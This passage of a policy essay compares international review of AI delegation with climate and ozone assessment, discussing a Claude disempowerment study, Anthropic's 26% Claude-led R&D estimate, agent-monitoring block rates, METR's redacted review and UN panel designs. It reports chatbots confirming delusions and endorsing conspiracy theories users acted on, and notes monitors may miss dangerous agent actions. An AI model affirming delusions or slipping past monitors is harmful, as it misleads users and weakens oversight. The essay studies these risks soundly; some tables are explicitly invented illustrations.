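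Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone might let a chatbot write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment might not express what they think about the forest. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user coming back to express regret.

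An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential, and checked the moderate and severe cases for signs of actual harm.

| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
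|---|---|---|---|
| Of beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Of value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Of actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were therefore rare. The most common kind appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 such cases daily. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. Others had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it.

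About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all use, so a rise in total use might come almost entirely from conversations in which this problem rarely occurs.

The reliability of these rates depends on the classifier. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a program that rated everything "mild" would meet it on every conversation except the severe ones. Because the events are so rare, even a few false alarms matter. If the procedure wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the highest figure in the table. The first screening also lost a little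 over 10% of the conversations it should have kept, which pushes the rates down. Sharma and colleagues also found that in some conversations flagged as users submitting to the AI, users were actually demanding that Claude call them "Master".

The time trend comes from separate conversations on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. In these, moderate or severe potential appeared to become more common, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the new models caused the apparent increase. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The main sample covers only one week, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

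In the same feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to the flagged conversations more often than to others, so they evidently liked many of them at the time. A company that trained its models on such ratings alone could make the problem worse without noticing.

Sharma and colleagues say the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. They could examine only single conversations, so they could not follow a person over months. They also regard gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural problem than the one they measured. A citizen could get accurate, tactful help from a chatbot every day, in conversations that would all rate "none", while governments and employers needed that citizen less and less.

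### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Delegation inside an AI company matters to people outside it because it means the company's AI systems help build their own successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

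Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. One instance of Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate instance then rated the tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. No work in the sample reached level 5.

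So the 26% describes work that people still supervised. It also relies on Claude's rating of its own contribution. Anthropic's main alternative would be to ask its staff. In May 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Claude can look at thousands of tasks in detail, but if it tends to overrate its own contribution, a larger sample will not correct that. A newer model might also rate the same work differently.

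The rise is also steep partly because of the scale used to measure it. By August, more than 90% of the work involved at least "collaboration" between people and AI, so over 64% was at least collaborative but did not count as led by Claude. A modest improvement in the model could make much of that work count as led by Claude within a few months. The share did rise from under 1% to 26% by Anthropic's definition, but this does not mean that Claude became 26 times as important.

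The share of work led by AI can also rise without people handing over any work they used to do. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's AI safety blog called "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month without AI. It now completes the same 100 in the same way, plus 35 small experiments, all led by AI, that nobody would have bothered with before. The AI-led share has gone from zero to 26%. Some of Anthropic's figure could come from this effect, but readers cannot tell how much from the percentage alone.

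The company's figures on oversight bear more directly on the question of control. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. An automated monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which a human reviewer sees around 50, or one in 2,000. That may be sensible, since no staff could read everything. The low blocking rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses dangerous actions.

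### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot measure how much the company used AI to build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. The companies therefore have a kind of control over the evidence that CFC producers never had.

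Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

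The public part of METR's case rests on an index that combines models' scores on many tests. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
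| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It also found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This finding is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work if most of the work it leads is less important.

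METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits much of the evidence behind these judgements. It states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

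Anthropic's reason for deleting passages is serious. A full account of how it trains models faster might help its rivals do the same, which would conflict with the aim of helping the public judge whether AI is moving too quickly. But the company also benefits commercially from secrecy, and readers who cannot see the deleted passages cannot tell which motive led to the deletions.

The company limited both what METR could examine and what it could publish. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

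Access to the unpublished figures still made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence may well have been accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

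In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump. That argument fails once unreleased internal models are included.

METR's conclusion deserves weight because it comes from competent people who saw the data. But nobody else can repeat the work, whereas rival researchers could repeat the CFC-11 measurements. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, which would at least let one group check another. Even then, the evaluators would be measuring how fast models improve, which delegation affects, and would learn little about how much influence people keep over the result.

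### Expert opinion in place of measurement

Researchers can ask experts to estimate the size of harms that nobody can measure. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI and estimated how likely each was to cause different levels of harm by late 2030.

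The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations carry on as they are. They gave the highest probability, 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9–26.4%), to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or hacking. Even with practical safeguards in place, they put all 24 risks above 5%.

This figure is based on expert opinion, although its decimal point and confidence interval make it look like a measurement. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, and the experts could all be wrong together. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

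On that scale, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output. Two experts who both answered 15% may therefore have had very different events in mind.

The method is particularly ill-suited to slow harms. The experts rated the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks on the list, but not overreliance on AI. An expert who was certain that reliance on AI would do enormous damage by 2050 could still have given it a low score, because the question covered only the years to 2030. And if a second panel gave it a higher score in a few years' time, readers could not tell whether reliance had grown or the experts had changed their minds.

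IPCC authors also use expert judgement, but they apply it to temperature records and other observations that anyone can examine. Saeri and colleagues chose the Delphi method because their panel had few such records for many of its risks. Their results show what informed people worry about and whom they hold responsible, mostly AI developers and governments, but cannot show whether a harm is growing.

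### Yearly flows and accumulated dependence

None of this evidence can be added together.

| Evidence | What it counts | Period | Who holds the underlying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs of disempowerment | One week, plus about a year of user feedback | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's estimate | Share of research work that Claude leads | February to August 2026 | Anthropic |
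| METR's assessment | Speed at which models improve | March 2024 to October 2026 | Anthropic |
| Saeri and colleagues | Expert opinion | Late 2025 | Public |

Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) can combine halons and CFCs in one measure because chemists know how their effects compare. Nobody knows how to weigh an AI-led experiment against a break-up message written by a chatbot, or whether the comparison makes sense, so the two can't currently be combined into a similar measure of delegation.

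Even within a single field, researchers disagree on what to count. Epoch AI, a research group whose rating scale Anthropic adopted, had listed just over sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automated each. It called the list a best first attempt. Anthropic's tree has 542 categories, so percentages from the two cannot be compared. Sharma and colleagues also do not treat every lost skill as disempowering. By their definition, a sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters, though someone worried about the satellites failing would disagree.

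The baseline records are short, and some are already losing continuity. In June 2026 Anthropic changed the methods behind its regular index of economic use because chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI (Anthropic 2026). If someone stops asking a chatbot for advice and has an agent do the whole job, the number of chats falls while delegation rises. Scientists at Mauna Loa have also replaced their carbon dioxide instruments, but they can test old and new instruments on the same bottle of reference gas.

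The concentration of a gas in the atmosphere is also a stock, whereas counts of weekly conversations or monthly tasks are closer to a flow. These counts leave out accumulated dependence: the skills people have lost, the staff who have left and the alternatives that no longer exist. A country could hold its use of AI steady for ten years while its dependence grew in all these ways.

The study of Polish doctors cited in the Safety Report comes closer to measuring a stock, because it looked at what the doctors could still do without AI. The result covers one skill in one procedure. It suggests that some doctors may rely on the AI, but a hospital manager could still switch it off.

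## Which features of the climate and ozone regimes could carry over

Governments have already copied one feature of the ozone and climate regimes by requiring the UN's AI panel to report on a schedule. They could easily add a fixed scale for expressing confidence. Independent data would help a review of delegation more, but it is much harder to get. An international power to tighten rules could not be used yet, because no treaty limits what people may delegate to AI.

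| Feature | Condition under which it worked | Do AI arrangements meet it? | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date in the founding text | No small group of governments could hold up the date | Largely, until the Assembly's review in 2027–28 | A renewed yearly duty, plus a fuller assessment every few years |
| Assessment separate from decisions but tied to a meeting | Delegates had time to read the report and power to act on it | The meeting exists but cannot set rules | Earlier publication and a duty to reply |
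| Calibrated language repeated across editions | Authors returned to much the same question each time | No | Standing questions and a fixed scale |
| Power to tighten rules without a new treaty | A binding treaty already listed what it controlled, with amounts | Not internationally; partly in EU law | A first set of rules |
| Data independent of those under review | Outsiders could take measurements without permission | Rarely | Tests where people use AI, and legal access to company records |
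| Collective review that names no country | Governments shared a numerical aim | No | An agreed aim, with findings for each type of service |

### A fixed date

A few governments have delayed agreement on the IPCC's AR7 dates for almost three years. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol does not allow governments to delay the ozone assessments in this way.

The UN panel's yearly duty comes from a General Assembly resolution, so a majority could end it more easily than if it came from a treaty. A minority cannot block it because the Assembly can vote, as it did when it appointed the panel's members over American objections. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets no expiry date, so the panel and the Global Dialogue would presumably continue if the Assembly's review in 2027–28 ended without a decision. However, the resolution names host events for the Dialogue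 only for 2026 and 2027.

A yearly report is not ideal for a slow harm, because a real change in one year may be too small to distinguish from chance. The scientists tracking CFC-11 needed several years of data to rule out the weather as an explanation. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggested that UN reports on AI follow a cycle of several years. The panel could publish the same few measurements every year and a full assessment of what they mean every three or four years. The Assembly could write both intervals into a renewed mandate.

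### A meeting that has to respond

The ozone panels report to a meeting that can change the rules. IPCC reports, by contrast, had no formal role in judging governments' collective progress until the Paris Agreement created the global stocktake, as Hughes notes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. For a proposed panel on drug-resistant infections, she recommends that both the panel and the negotiations be designed to hold governments accountable on the basis of the findings.

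She also warns that a formal role brings more political pressure. The AR7 dispute supports this, since governments had much less reason to fight over the timetable before the stocktake depended on it. A panel whose reports feed into a decision therefore especially needs a date that is hard to change.

The UN panel must present its report at the Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the first one, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. But the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) allotted one hour to the panel's report, which delegates had received only days before.

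Governments could improve this without giving the Dialogue any new powers. The panel could publish three months earlier, and each government could agree to reply in writing to a short list of findings, saying what it will do or why it won't act. A written reply is far weaker than an ozone adjustment, but it would leave a record for parliaments, journalists and courts to use, much as Dutch courts used an IPCC range that governments had never approved line by line.

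### The same questions in the same words

The IPCC's statements on human-caused warming are informative mainly because six reports addressed roughly the same question. The UN panel could adopt the IPCC's scale in its next report, but the scale would be of little use unless later reports addressed the same questions.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an AI panel begin by writing a "Conceptual Framework", an idea taken from IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that assesses biodiversity. The framework is intended to give researchers a common language so that they can combine separate strands of work. For delegation, the panel would have to define use, reliance and loss of influence before anyone collected figures.

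At first, evidence would probably be limited and agreement low on most questions. Under the IPCC's guidance, assessors could then describe the evidence but not attach a probability. This is no reason to delay the first assessment, because the IPCC's 1990 and 1995 statements had no probability either, and readers can still see how far the judgement has moved since.

### Limits that governments can adjust

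*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the risk, alternative technologies, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. These three conditions made tighter limits acceptable. Governments could adopt the limits quickly because the 1987 treaty had already listed the chemicals and set amounts for them.

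No AI treaty has such a list. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes the Council of Europe's AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention's members agreed on principles for protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it has no numerical limits to adjust.

The most familiar number in AI policy is the computing power used to train a model. Bommasani gives the example of a since-revoked order by President Biden that required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Researchers disagree about whether such thresholds are a good guide to risk. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a threshold would need frequent adjustment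 to keep covering models as capable as those it was written for. Computing power is also a poor proxy for delegation, since a small, cheap model can rank applicants for public housing.

European law comes closer to what a review of delegation would need. Velasco and colleagues note that the high-risk uses of AI listed in the EU's AI Act include some in education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission can add uses within the listed areas without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. If an annual report showed that officials in some service were losing the ability to check AI decisions, the Commission would have evidence for adding that service's use of AI to the list.

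### Data from outside the AI companies

Most information about AI starts inside companies, whereas anyone downwind of a factory can sample the air. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that industry produced 51 of the most notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15. It also cites a review that found major developers publish almost nothing about the effects of their models.

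Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would collect confidential data from companies, then combine and anonymise it for researchers. They suggest that government AI safety institutes could take this role. However, an intermediary may see only what a company chooses to hand over. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for months and still could not publish much of their best evidence. Pouget and colleagues mention reporting requirements as one way to get accurate information, along with legal protection for companies that provide it. Without such a requirement, an intermediary would mainly organise the information that companies disclose voluntarily.

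Jackson and colleagues recommend an industry-led centre where AI companies would quickly share information about risks. That could help with urgent security problems, but it would not make the data independent of the companies.

However, the organisations that use AI hold much of the evidence on dependence. A researcher who wants to know how many benefit claims an office could process without AI can test the office's staff, without help from the company that built the model. Independent data may therefore be easier to get on delegation than on what the newest models can do, although a ministry may be no more willing than a company to let outside researchers in.

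### Judging the total

The first global stocktake found that countries were collectively off track to meet their agreed temperature goal. Governments accepted this blunt finding partly because it named none of them. Without an agreed goal, nobody could have calculated the shortfall. Governments have no shared goal for delegation to AI, and many would reject the idea that less of it is better. They might more easily agree on a goal for control, for instance that a public body should be able, within a month, to review and reverse any decision made by AI.

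Not naming individual countries could help with the data problem, because a ministry might let auditors test its staff if the international report gave only totals. But the report would share the stocktake's weakness, since no ministry would have to fix anything. The UN panel already names countries when it compares their computing power, so a rule against naming them would also limit what it can now report.

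Companies should not get the same protection. There are few leading AI developers, so a finding about "the industry" would shield each of them. A government also needs to know which supplier it depends on.

### Rival designs for an AI panel

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They argued that experts already disagreed about these and might come to disagree more, and that some risks would require international action before any harm occurred. They wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers.

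Ho and colleagues were not confident that a body like the IPCC would work for AI, especially one with broad political representation. IPCC authors can fall back on established science when governments pressure them, but in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. Ho and colleagues thought less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

Pouget and colleagues, drawing on a workshop in July 2024, concluded that no single body could be quick, rigorous and inclusive at once, so they proposed two separate processes. The UN would run a slow one modelled on the IPCC, in which governments would help produce a broad report and so come to accept its findings. In the other, which would have a permanent host, independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year.

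They found drawbacks in all three hosts they considered. The network of AI safety institutes included too few countries, the OECD was unlikely to admit China as an equal partner, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had less secure funding.

Bommasani distinguishes between gathering evidence and getting scientists to agree on what it means. He thinks the International AI Safety Report gathers evidence well but that no established body works on building agreement. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to do this. It could try a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

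Such surveys could help a panel judge how far experts agree, which it would need to know to use calibrated language. But NeurIPS is a poor place to study delegation. It depends heavily on industry funding, which Bommasani acknowledges could create pressure, and its researchers generally know more about models than about benefit offices or hospital wards.

Velasco and colleagues compare existing panels in their United Nations University brief. The next table combines their comparison with details from Pouget and colleagues and adds the UN's AI panel.

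| Panel | What governments do with the text | Funding | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN radiation committee (1955) | Review drafts but do not approve them | UN regular budget | Only 31 member countries; slow to take up new issues |
| IPCC (1988) | Approve the summary line by line | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | Slow and open to political bargaining |
| IPBES (2012) | Approve the summary, usually in less detail | Trust fund that needs constant fundraising | Has to reconcile research with indigenous and local knowledge |
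| UN AI panel (2025) | Hear updates up to twice a year | Secretariat support from existing UN resources, plus voluntary contributions | No government has agreed to the findings |

The proposals differ most over how far governments should shape the text. Pouget and colleagues expect involvement to make governments more committed, but involvement is uneven even in the IPCC. Hughes reports that roughly 120 of its 195 member governments attend plenary sessions and only about 40 actively take part in decisions and approvals. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI but noted that governments with an interest in low estimates of risk had put pressure on the IPCC. The participants expected AI developers to have similar incentives.

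Involving governments in an assessment also does not guarantee that they will accept it. Velasco and colleagues give the example of an international assessment of agricultural science that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. Governments took part in the process, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the result.

Governments would probably contribute most to a review of delegation to AI by telling the experts beforehand which decisions worry them and responding to the findings afterwards. Line-by-line government approval is especially unsuitable for such a review because ministers would be editing an assessment of their own departments' use of AI.

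Bommasani warns that parallel assessment bodies can fragment a consensus, while Pouget and colleagues want them to complement each other. The CFC-11 case suggests that both are partly right, since the two air-sampling networks could check each other only because they measured the same gas. AI panels would do better to collect data separately but share definitions of reliance, because otherwise nobody will be able to compare their results.

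### What the UN adopted

The UN panel has much of what Ho and colleagues recommended. It has a buffer between experts and governments, members from all regions, and a mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The main difference is that its members are individual experts instead of governments. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, was one of Ho's co-authors.

The General Assembly followed only part of Pouget and colleagues' advice. It gave the panel a broad subject that includes opportunities as well as risks, and the International AI Safety Report has continued alongside the panel. But the Assembly did not create the slow process with deep government involvement that Pouget and colleagues thought the UN was best placed to run.

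The panel is closer to the UN radiation committee, which Pouget and colleagues considered a less suitable model for AI because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not cover the technology's economic benefits. There are therefore two fast reports by independent experts and none that governments have agreed to.

Bommasani's paper and the United Nations University brief appeared after the August 2025 resolution, so neither could have influenced it. Velasco and colleagues approve of the decision to make the panel independent, though Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office and is not a disinterested judge. In their comparison, they associate a regular budget with stability and warn that reliance on donors may influence priorities, which raises a doubt about the panel because part of its funding comes from donors. They also suggest adding short, targeted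 reviews to the broad ones. The resolution already allowed for these, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the panel has begun to publish them as thematic briefs.

### A yearly chapter on delegation

The UN panel's annual report would be a natural place for a recurring chapter on delegation. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas in the first report, one of which includes individual autonomy.

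A chapter on all delegation would be too broad to repeat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The chapter's authors could likewise choose about ten kinds of decision and keep the list for at least five years. Good candidates are decisions that many countries make in large numbers, such as assessing benefit claims, shortlisting job applicants and reading medical scans. For each, they would report the same measurements every year:

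| Question | Measurement | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| How much do people use AI? | Share of decisions that AI drafts or makes | Ministries, hospitals and employers, with company data as a check |
| Do people still check its work? | Share of planted errors that staff correct | National audit offices |
| Could they manage without it? | Cases that staff complete correctly in a test without AI | Audit offices and university researchers |
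| Could they change course? | Months needed to change supplier or return the work to people | Public bodies, with auditors checking contracts and plans |

If staff rarely overrule an AI system, the system may be nearly always right, or nobody may really be checking. Auditors need planted errors to tell the difference, and they can avoid harming claimants by adding these errors to copies of old cases. The review would also record who decided to introduce the system and who can withdraw it.

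These are invented results for benefit claims in one country:

| Measurement | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that AI drafts | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Planted errors that staff correct | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Claims completed correctly without AI (2028 = 100) | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Months needed to change supplier | 6 | 8 | 13 |

The use of AI hardly changes, so a report on use alone would miss the problem. The other three rows show dependence building up.

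The authors would then have to decide how confident to be. Suppose auditors planted 200 errors each year. The standard error of the change between 2028 and 2029, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{200}+\frac{0.71\times 0.29}{200}}\approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 percentage points. The observed fall of 9 points is about twice that. If the authors had no earlier reason to expect a rise or a fall, they could put the probability of a real decline at about 98%, which is "extremely likely" on the IPCC's scale. With only 50 planted errors, the standard error would be 8.6 points and the probability about 85%, so the same fall would be only "likely".

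This calculation accounts only for chance. If the 2029 errors were harder to spot, the fall might not reflect a real decline, so auditors would need a secret set of cases matched for difficulty. Offices might also train their staff for the test, which would make the results harder to interpret but would give the staff practice at the work.

The UN panel could not run these tests itself, because its mandate is to assess existing research. The ozone panels likewise depend on monitoring networks that sample the air between reports. National audit offices are promising candidates to run the tests in the public sector, since many are legally independent of the ministries they examine and can already demand records from them. They usually cannot demand records from private employers, so hiring figures would depend on employers volunteering them or on new reporting rules. Audit offices in poorer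 countries would also need money for the work. A dozen willing countries would be enough to start, and the chapter could report the number of countries in which each measurement had worsened.

The response to an assessment would come at the Global Dialogue. The General Assembly listed "robust human oversight" among the Dialogue's subjects, and the co-chairs choose the main topics. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, the next Dialogue is on 3–4 May 2027 in New York, co-chaired by representatives of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

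That is too soon for results, but governments could settle the list of decisions and the definitions in the "common understandings" they are due to negotiate. The panel could then publish a trial as a thematic brief and present the first full set of figures in Geneva in 2028, if the Assembly has kept both bodies going.

Many governments are more worried about having too little AI than too much. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary of the 2026 Dialogue are AI's promise for development and the gaps in countries' access and skills. These governments may see little use in a chapter that treats every increase in AI use as a warning. They have more reason to care about how long it would take to replace a foreign supplier that raised its prices or withdrew its service.

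The present resolution does not require governments to answer the panel. When the Assembly reviews the mandate, it could require a written reply from each government that takes part in the tests. The government in the invented example would then have to explain how its benefit staff will regain the ability to work without AI, or state publicly that it accepts the loss.

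## Where the comparison with climate and ozone breaks down

A review of delegation to AI would assess a different kind of harm from ozone loss or climate change. Delegation can spread much faster than a gas builds up, many people want it, and lost skills may not recover as ozone does. Ozone and climate change also differ from each other in some of these respects, which partly explains why governments ended most CFC use within a decade while carbon dioxide emissions kept rising.

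### A seven-year cycle and a six-month change

At Mauna Loa, the average concentration of carbon dioxide rose from about 407 parts per million in 2017 to 425 in 2024. That is an increase of 18 parts per million, or 4.4%, over the length of a seven-year IPCC cycle. If doubling the concentration eventually warms the planet by 3°C, this increase will eventually add

$$3\times\log_2\left(\frac{425}{407}\right)\approx 0.19^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

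A fifth of a degree of warming is serious, but a government reading the report at the end of the assessment cycle would be dealing with much the same atmosphere as at the start.

Anthropic estimates, relying on Claude's ratings, that the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% to about 26% in six months. With change this fast, a reviewer's evidence could soon be out of date. The estimate covers one company and starts from almost nothing, so it does not show that delegation is doing more harm than carbon dioxide.

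Anthropic gave figures only for February and August 2026. Suppose that the share was following an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technology often does, and that it stayed on that curve:

| Date | Share led by AI | Basis | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | Anthropic (under 1%) | Four-yearly, yearly, quarterly |
| May 2026 | 6% | Assumed | Quarterly |
| August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic | Quarterly |
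| November 2026 | 67% | Assumed | Quarterly |
| February 2027 | 92% | Assumed | Yearly, quarterly |

The next four-yearly report would use data from February 2030, about three years after AI had taken the lead in most of the work. Yearly reports would show 1% and then 92%, with no data from the months when people could still have decided how much to hand over. Quarterly reports would show the rise in progress, but in May they would show only an increase from 1% to 6%, which a change in the rating method might explain. The real curve may flatten well before 92%, since the remaining work is presumably harder to delegate.

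The UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, between Anthropic's two dates and about two months before the company published the figures. The IPCC is even slower. Bomzan notes that it selected the writers for its current reports only in August 2025. The first of those reports would appear 32 months later under the fastest option being considered.

However, delegation probably moves fastest in AI companies. A benefits office has to buy a system, train its staff and sometimes wait for a change in the law, and its officials may take years to lose their skills. A reviewer who tracks dependence in public services can therefore work more slowly than one who tracks AI research. Frequent measurements can also fill the gaps between assessments, as weekly air samples do for ozone.

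Better measurement would not make governments respond faster. Even an adjustment under the ozone treaty, an unusually quick procedure, takes at least a year from proposal to effect, which is as long as the whole rise in the table took.

### When people want to delegate

No government wanted a thinner ozone layer, and nobody welcomed the news that CFC-11 emissions were rising. A rise in delegation can be good news. These are invented results for a benefits office that starts using AI to decide claims:

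| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide a claim | 30 days | 2 days |
| Wrong decisions | 7% | 4% |
| Refusals that an official can explain | 95% | 55% |
| Claims that staff could decide without AI | 100% | 60% |

Panel members could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the office had improved. A claimant waiting for rent money may care most about speed, while one whose claim has failed may care most about an explanation. More data would not settle how many days of waiting an explanation is worth. If the panel describes the last two rows as a loss of influence that outweighs the gains, it is making a value judgement.

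Income and health statistics cannot settle the matter either. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of any realistic way to restore it. Under this definition, people could be disempowered while staying alive and prosperous. An assessor would have to think that influence matters for its own sake, or that prosperity will not last without it, to call this a catastrophe.

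Climate assessment also involves values, so the contrast with delegation is easy to exaggerate. Fossil fuels heat homes and move food, and some people have expected to gain from warming. The IPCC estimated what would happen at different temperatures, and governments decided how much warming was too much, adopting the 2°C limit in Cancún in 2010. A panel on delegation could similarly describe what people gain and lose under several arrangements and leave the choice to governments.

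The comparison still fails in one respect, because the harm of delegating to AI may come from part of its benefit, which is not having to decide. A family that burns gas wants only the heat, and a heat pump running on clean electricity can provide that without the carbon dioxide. Someone who hands their pension investments to an AI system may want to stop thinking about them, but doing so means losing practice at choosing investments.

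Most people, including enthusiasts for AI, would presumably want to be able to change their minds. A panel could therefore find the widest agreement by focusing on losses that people cannot undo. But it would then leave out some temporary losses that matter a great deal, such as five years in which nobody could explain why a family had lost its benefits.

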